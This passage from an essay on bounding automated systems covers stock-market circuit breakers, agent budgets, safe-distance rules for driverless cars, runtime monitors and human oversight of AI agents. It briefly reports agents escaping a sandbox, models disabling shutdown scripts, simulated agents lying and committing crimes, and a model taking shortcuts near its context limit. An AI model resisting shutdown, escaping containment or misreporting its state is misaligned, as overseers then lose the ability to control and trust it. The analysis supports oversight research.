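After the 2010 Flash Crash, US exchanges introduced price bands that stop a share from trading too far from its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% in either direction, and it used to be twice as wide just after the market opened. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Whatever causes a price to fall, the bands prevent trades like the sale of Accenture shares for one cent that day.

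On 24 August 2015, however, the pauses became part of the problem. Share prices fell sharply when the market opened, and staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many involved exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Normally, if a fund becomes cheaper than the shares it owns, traders buy the fund and sell the shares, which brings the prices back together. That morning many of the shares were paused or had not started trading, so traders couldn't tell what a fund was worth or protect themselves if they bought it. One Vanguard fund fell 32% while the shares it held fell only 9%.

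Bands can also delay a recovery. Suppose a fund that is worth $100 falls to $70 and reopens with a 10% band. If it reopens after each pause at the price where it stopped, it will pause at $77, $84.70 and $93.17 before it can get back to $100. Each pause is reasonable for a fund whose price is moving fast, but the rule doesn't distinguish a correction from a crash.

Exchanges later changed how shares reopen after a pause. They also have a separate rule that stops trading across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, which avoids the problem of pausing a fund's shares one by one. This rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and a group of exchanges and other firms concluded it worked as intended. However, the exchanges in the group were judging their own rule, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without it.

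China tried a similar rule with much worse results. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 share index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index reached both limits on the first day. On 7 January it reached the 5% limit within a quarter of an hour, and the 7% limit a couple of minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

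The likely reason is that the limit gave people a new reason to sell. Someone who has to raise cash by the end of the day can usually wait to see whether prices recover. If the market might close at any moment, it is safer to sell now, and each sale brings the closure nearer. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), the economists Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing showed in a mathematical model that a halt can make prices more volatile in this way and make the limit more likely to be reached.

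The Chinese limits were also close to the size of the market's normal moves, since the index had moved by more than 5% several times in the second half of 2015. The two limits were also close together, so after the first pause, a further fall of only two percentage points would end trading for the day. But the rule doesn't explain the whole fall. Investors were also worried about China's currency, and although prices rose on the day after regulators suspended the rule, they fell much further later in the month.

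A hop limit works well partly because useful packets rarely come near it, and a packet can't change its behavior as it approaches the limit. Traders, however, can tell when a price is nearing its limit and act on that knowledge.

### Budgets for language-model agents

Companies that provide language models limit how many requests and how much text a customer can send per minute. Toolkits for building agents add their own limits. OpenAI's, for example, stops a run after 10 turns unless the programmer chooses another number. Owners can also set a spending limit on an account or a payment card.

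These limits are most useful against loops that use a lot of something countable, but they can miss slow ones. The nine-day conversation between Ash and Flux used fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, which any token limit high enough for ordinary work would have allowed. A one-day time limit would have ended the conversation, which is a good reason to limit time as well as tokens.

Choosing a time limit for agents is harder than choosing a limit for network packets, because useful tasks vary so much in length. A 30-minute limit would have stopped the OpenAI agent that escaped its sandbox after about an hour, but it would also stop any agent doing legitimate work that takes an hour. An owner could use a short limit for an agent that can spend money or contact strangers and a longer one for an agent that only reads and writes files.

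Limits on each agent also do little to control a group's total activity. About 40 agents on Epoch AI's website together sent about 200 requests a minute, and a limit of ten a minute per agent would not have stopped them. Epoch AI could have limited the total, but that might also have shut out ordinary visitors. The agents' owner is better placed to limit the total because it can give them one shared allowance.

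A shared allowance matters even more when agents can start other agents. Suppose an agent has 100 steps left and starts two helpers. If each helper also gets 100 steps and can start two more, the total number of steps has no limit. If each helper gets one step fewer than the agent that started it, the number of generations is limited, but the number of agents can still double a hundred times. If the first agent has to divide its 100 steps among its helpers, all the agents together can never take more than 100. But one helper stuck in a loop can use up the others' share, so the owner may also need to limit each agent.

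Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop what it started, such as Ash's background programs or the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another. An owner can reduce the problem by giving every file, scheduled job and login that an agent creates the same expiry as the agent, but an email sent to a stranger can't expire. Stopping halfway can also cause harm, for example if an agent has cancelled a customer's old flight but not yet booked the new one. Similarly, a driverless car can't just switch off in the middle of a junction when its time is up. The limit should therefore leave enough time or money to finish safely.

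Language-model agents may also react to limits they can see, as traders do. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to be running out of room for text, even when it had plenty left. Cognition's solution was to give the model room for a million tokens but stop it at 200,000, so that it never seemed to be near the end. In Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when the game had a deadline. Both results suggest testing an agent close to its limit as well as far from it, though neither shows how agents in general respond.

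## Rules enforced during operation and across owners

Unlike an agent's spending limit, which can stay the same whatever happens around the agent, the safe gap between two cars depends on how fast they are moving and how hard each can brake. A driverless car therefore has to recalculate the gap as it drives, and to do that it must assume something about the car ahead.

### Safe distances and what they assume

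Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems. They accept that no car can always avoid an accident, since a car surrounded by others can't stop one of them from swerving into it. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident, provided that other road users stay within stated limits.

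For a car that follows another along a single lane, the minimum gap is

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the rear car's speed and w is the front car's. The rear car takes t seconds to respond and might accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance in which the front car can stop. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

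Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. The minimum gap is then 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

Suppose the front car has better brakes than the rule assumes and slows at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², so it stops in 20 metres instead of 25. The rear car follows the rule but has 5 metres less than it needs to stop, and it hits the front car at about 23 km/h.

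A larger B would make this less likely but lengthen every gap. With no limit on B, the rear car must treat the car ahead as stationary, which gives a gap of 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised that traffic could not flow normally this way, and wanted regulators to choose reasonable values.

The right value is hard to find. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that a car's hardest braking can depend on new tyres, upgraded brakes and even the strength of the driver's leg. They also found a case that the formula misses. Suppose both cars are again travelling at 20 metres a second. The rear car responds after a second without accelerating and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the front car manages only 4. The rear car needs 45 metres to stop and the front car needs 50, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero.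 But the front car starts slowing first, and the rear car gains 4 metres on it before their speeds match, so they collide if the gap was smaller than that.

This doesn't refute the original proof, which covered only front cars that brake harder than the rear car, but it shows how easily someone can use a proven formula outside the conditions of its proof. Koopman and colleagues published a corrected version and proposed dividing driving conditions into small categories, such as a dry flat road or an icy hill, and proving safety separately for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified which category it is in.

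*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of the following-distance rule, checked step by step by a program called a theorem prover, and a method for turning the proven model into code. This makes algebra errors much less likely, but it can't establish how hard the car ahead will brake.

Owners can at least agree on what their machines should assume about others. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the guide to its RSS software, explains why every car should use the same acceleration and braking values. A car that will drive gently might be safe with a shorter gap, but the cars around it can't predict that it will. A 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE sets minimum assumptions about other road users. Its companion guidance warns that following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

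RSS also scales well to many cars. A car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and then follow the strictest one, because the rules never require it to speed up for one neighbour and brake for another. But RSS protects only against collisions, so a row of robotaxis can block a junction while still satisfying the distance rule.

### A simple controller in reserve

A rule like this is useful only if something enforces it. In runtime assurance, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over when a more complex one is about to break a safety rule. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, and *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains how RSS fits into it:

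1. The complex controller, such as a neural network, drives the car.
2. A monitor keeps checking whether the gap ahead is still safe.
3. If it isn't, the monitor hands control to the simple controller, which brakes.
4. The complex controller gets control back once the gap is comfortably safe.

Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller. This suits long operation because, in principle, an owner can retrain or replace the complex part without repeating the whole safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this property "separation" and argues that a widely used way of certifying such systems breaks it. This could happen if engineers set the monitor's threshold using records of the old software's driving, because new software may get the car into situations that those records don't contain.

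Developers have begun to put similar checks around language-model agents. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) cites several of these tools, including AgentSpec, which lets an owner write rules that the software checks before the agent acts. For example, a rule could block any payment to a new recipient until the owner confirms it. AgentSpec's developers reported in 2025 that it prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs in tests with programming agents. That is a large improvement, but an agent that attempts thousands of actions could still do a lot of damage through the unsafe ones that AgentSpec misses.

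Rules are harder to enforce when they require judgement. Software can check exactly whether a payment is under $20, but not whether it is sensible. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that agents propose to a company's cloud computers. The gate can guarantee that every change goes through the approval procedure, but the judgement that a change is safe is still probabilistic. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of language models that advise on running industrial plants, also keeps the model's proposals separate from an independent evaluator, but states that it does not inherit the formal guarantees of a verified system.

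Finding a safe fallback is also harder for an office agent than for a car, which can usually brake. An agent managing a shop can probably refuse one purchase without harm, but refusing every purchase would empty the shelves. Even braking is safe only in a narrow sense, as Waymo's stopped cars showed in San Francisco.

Calls for checks outside the model increased after the Emergence World simulations. Verdict quotes Satya Nitta, Emergence's chief executive, saying that "no amount of model-level guardrails" will keep such systems predictable over time. He wants a separate safety layer based on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system obeys a stated rule. That advice suits his company's business, but an outside check would certainly have worked against some of the crimes in his simulated towns. Software that blocks every request to start a fire, for example, works whatever the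 agent intends. An outside check could also have compared an agent's claim to be out of credits with the town's accounts, but lies about anything the accounts didn't record would have been much harder to catch.

Formal proof needs a precise statement of what must not happen and a model of the surroundings. According to *Assured Autonomy*, autonomous systems often lack both, because their surroundings are partly unknown and can change without warning, and because many new kinds of system have no clear, agreed requirements. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime checks because no design or testing method can guarantee that a system will behave only in ways its designers anticipated. But these checks also contain assumptions, such as the value of B in the formula for the gap between cars.

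Researchers have also extended the method to groups. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes the Distributed Simplex Architecture, in which every agent runs its own safety check and the combined checks guarantee the group's safety. This is promising for one company's drones, but among agents with different owners, the guarantee would hold only if all the owners installed compatible checks.

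### Learners that adapt to being stopped

Earlier researchers tried to build good behaviour into the agents themselves. Some worried that an agent might learn to avoid being switched off because interruptions reduce its reward. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined a "safely interruptible" agent as one that learns the same behaviour in the long run whether or not people interrupt it. They showed that some common learning methods already meet this definition.

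El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that the definition of safe interruptibility does not carry over to several learners. In their example, Adam rides in a self-driving car on a narrow road and Bob's car follows. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is very close, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely to reach its destination sooner. When it snows, Adam is afraid to brake even though he still has full control of his brakes.

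Other agents can also learn the wrong lesson from interruptions, even when no danger is involved. Suppose two warehouse robots earn 10 points each if both use aisle A, 6 each if both use aisle B, and nothing if they choose different aisles. The first robot always heads for A, but staff redirect it to B 70% of the time. The second robot learns that choosing A earns it 3 points on average and choosing B earns it 4.2, so it settles on B. If staff later stop redirecting the first robot, the second will still go to B, and both will earn nothing.

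El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed deleting the interrupted moments from the experience every agent learns from. The second robot would then see only that A earns 10 points when nobody steps in. They proved that this works for agents that learn only about their own actions, as long as the agents can detect one another's interruptions. The proof also assumes that agents can see the full state of a fairly simple world. If the cars have separate owners, Bob's car would need a trustworthy signal from Adam's car whenever Adam took over.

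Today's language-model agents mostly don't learn this way while running, but they may still resist being stopped. In 2025 Palisade Research, a US non-profit, found that some models disabled a script about to shut them down, apparently to finish their tasks. Deleting interrupted moments from a running agent's experience wouldn't fix this, because the models already had the tendency when the test began.

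### Penalties for harming others

Another approach was to penalise side effects. Early methods mostly considered how an agent's actions would affect its own future options. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead rewarded an agent for leaving the world in a good state for others. When the agent finishes its task, its reward is roughly

α₁ × its own reward + α₂ × the reward it expects others to get afterwards

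The researchers call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". Their simulated workshop had only one key to the factory, which an agent could leave in either of two places. Suppose an agent loses 2 points by leaving the key somewhere convenient for the next agent, who saves 5 points as a result. If α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, the agent won't leave it there. If α₂ is 0.5, it will, because the next agent's 5 points count as 2.5, which is more than the 2 it loses. If α₂ is 0.3, they count as only 1.5, so it won't.

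Alamdari and colleagues also tried versions that consider the worst possible outcome or the agent that would be worst off. Another version penalises harm without rewarding help. Even then, the acting agent may cause some harm and do just enough good elsewhere to cancel it out.

These penalties require much more foresight than a bound does. The designer has to supply a range of guesses about what others value, and the method treats others' behaviour as fixed. Both the guesses and the assumed behaviour could become outdated in a long deployment among agents that learn. The owner also decides how much weight to give others' interests, and may prefer to give them none.

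*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) listed groups of agents as an open problem and noted that one agent might be able to undo another's side effects. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) divides the blame among agents that cause harm jointly. For example, two robots carrying large boxes may each fit down a corridor but block it if they meet. Splitting the blame gives each robot a reason to change its route, but someone first has to notice the blocked corridor and decide that it counts as harm.

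### People as a safeguard

Owners often rely on a person to catch whatever the software misses. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why this can fail. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts that are too hard to automate. The operator has to watch a process that rarely goes wrong and take over when it does. But people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they don't use.

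She also noticed that a good automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the operator finds out only when the controller can no longer compensate. Like Wiener, she saw that a person can't check each decision a faster computer makes, and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

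Bainbridge wrote about factories and aircraft, but a person who approves an agent's requests has a similar job. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. The company worries about "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve. The figure doesn't prove that this was happening, because most of the requests may have been reasonable. A better test would be to mix some harmful requests in with the others and count how many of the harmful ones users catch.

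In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of computer warnings about drug safety. Clinicians learned to ignore the warnings partly because many were irrelevant to the patient.

Other data from Anthropic, published in February 2026, suggest that people also change how they supervise with experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have been watching the work as a whole instead of approving each step. This is encouraging when a programmer is at the screen, but it doesn't help when an agent runs overnight with nobody watching.

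Even someone who never gets tired can't check every request from a large group of agents. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, checking them all takes 100 minutes. For 50 such agents, it takes about 83 hours a day. Reid and colleagues conclude that oversight has to move towards automatic limits as groups of agents grow.

People can also misjudge what they see even when they look carefully, as OpenAI's on-call staff did when they saw no need to stop the test behind the message board. Human approval therefore works best as a limit when the decisions are few and important and the person has time and a separate source of information, and it is a weak check on thousands of routine actions.

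### Where one owner's control ends

Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents by the rules that all their owners share. They define three tiers, and cases from earlier sections fit them roughly as follows:

| Tier | Shared rules | Who can stop the activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One owner sets them | The owner | Waymo's fleet |
| Federated governance | Several owners accept them in order to take part | The owners or whoever runs the shared system | Trading on a stock exchange |
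| Open environment | Voluntary standards at most | Each owner can stop only its own agents | Automatic email replies |

The remedies depend on the tier. In the first tier, the owner can inspect every agent's records and change all the agents at once. In the second, an exchange can halt trading but can't rewrite a member's program. In the third, an owner should distrust unknown agents by default, and any wider protection depends on owners adopting common standards.

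An owner can misjudge which tier it is in. A company may think that its customer-service agent talks only to people, but if customers send their own agents, the company is dealing with agents it doesn't control. An organisation can also enter another tier without choosing to. OpenAI's agents were all under one owner until they broke out and reached Hugging Face, and OpenAI never chose to put them on the open internet. Reid and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that organisations enter the other tiers by choosing to operate there.

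Some ordinary deterrents, such as the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit, also don't work on an agent, which may exist for only a few minutes. The report therefore recommends that an identifiable person or organisation be accountable for each agent.

### Identifying agents and undoing their actions

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) proposed technical systems to attribute actions to agents and their users, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and repair harm. They argue that training agents to behave well is not enough, just as roads need traffic lights as well as trained drivers.

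Attribution starts with identity binding, in which a service confirms who a person or company is and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. As in Zittrain's proposal for labels, the identity doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when necessary, much as internet providers can identify a customer for a criminal investigation. Other parts of the system could certify facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use, and attach them to an ID for that particular copy of the agent.

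Parts of this already exist. Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and an agent that logs in to a user's account leaves a record there, though many accounts identify the user only by a pseudonym. Chan and colleagues found no comparable system for agents that deal directly with one another. Since 2025, some companies' agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, have signed their web requests so that sites can verify which company they come from. The signature doesn't identify the user, and an agent that has escaped its sandbox has no reason to sign its requests. Signatures might therefore not have helped Transluce find out whose agents attacked the government websites.

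Chan and colleagues warn that identification could expose personal data, discourage whistleblowers and threaten people's safety, so they don't recommend it for every use. A reasonable compromise would be to require it for agents that spend money or sign contracts, but not for those that only read public pages.

Reversing an agent's actions is easiest where one organisation keeps the records. Wikipedia's editors, for example, can revert a page in seconds. In markets, cancelling a trade takes it away from the other party too. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. After Knight Capital's accident in 2012, they cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight had to bear most of its losses. If a firm could undo all its mistakes, it would have less reason to prevent them, and traders who had dealt with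 it honestly would lose money. There is no general way to reverse an agent's actions in open environments, and some actions, such as leaking a secret to a stranger, cannot be reversed at all.

### What reporting and liability rules require

Several laws now require companies to report serious incidents, but most define them by the damage done. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would probably count only under that last category, and even that is debatable.

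The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches and two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Once the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will generally have 15 days to report serious incidents. In the United States, companies must report crashes that involve automated driving, but that rule doesn't cover a robotaxi that blocks a street without hitting anything.

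These rules can easily miss emergent harm because each company reports on its own system. A loop between two companies' agents may look like a minor oddity in both sets of records. Aviation partly addresses this problem through confidential reports of near misses, which NASA has collected from pilots and controllers since 1976. Analysts can use these reports to notice a pattern before anybody is hurt. Companies have no comparable legal duty to report near misses between AI agents, though they may choose to publish them.

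Liability law decides who pays for harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California has since barred companies from using an AI's autonomy as a defense. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it, and these are the points in dispute when two programs that are harmless on their own do damage together.

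The EU's new product liability rules go further. They cover software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, and an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. But the rules cover only harm to individuals, such as injury, damaged property or lost personal data, so a pizza shop that loses money on a thousand false orders would have to rely on other law.

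### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would prevent the problem earlier, by not building such agents. They sort AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, the model decides which steps to take and when to stop, but people decide which functions it can use. At the fifth, the only level they call fully autonomous, the model writes and runs new code beyond limits set in advance.

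They reviewed the possible benefits and harms for values such as privacy, safety and accuracy, and found that risks to people grow as people give up control. Steps that are safe individually can cause harm together, and an agent that can write any code may find a way around its restrictions. They found no clear benefit that requires the fifth level. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

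Supporters of full autonomy reply that very capable systems could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people could build such systems and still keep some control. Their answer is reasonable, but a company whose agents wait for permission may lose customers to one whose agents don't. A rule for the whole industry would reduce that pressure.

A bigger difficulty is deciding which agents the rule would forbid. Programming agents already write and run code, usually inside a sandbox. If the sandbox counts as a limit set in advance, the rule would allow these agents, but OpenAI's agents showed that such a limit can fail. If the sandbox doesn't count, the rule would ban some of the most widely used agents.

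Keeping agents below the fifth level would remove some of the worst possibilities, because an agent can't use a tool that nobody has given it. It would not prevent emergent harm in general, since the two booksellers' pricing programs and the out-of-office responders caused such harm without writing any code. Bainbridge's problem also applies to a rule that relies on people to control less autonomous agents, because someone who approves nearly every request exercises little control.
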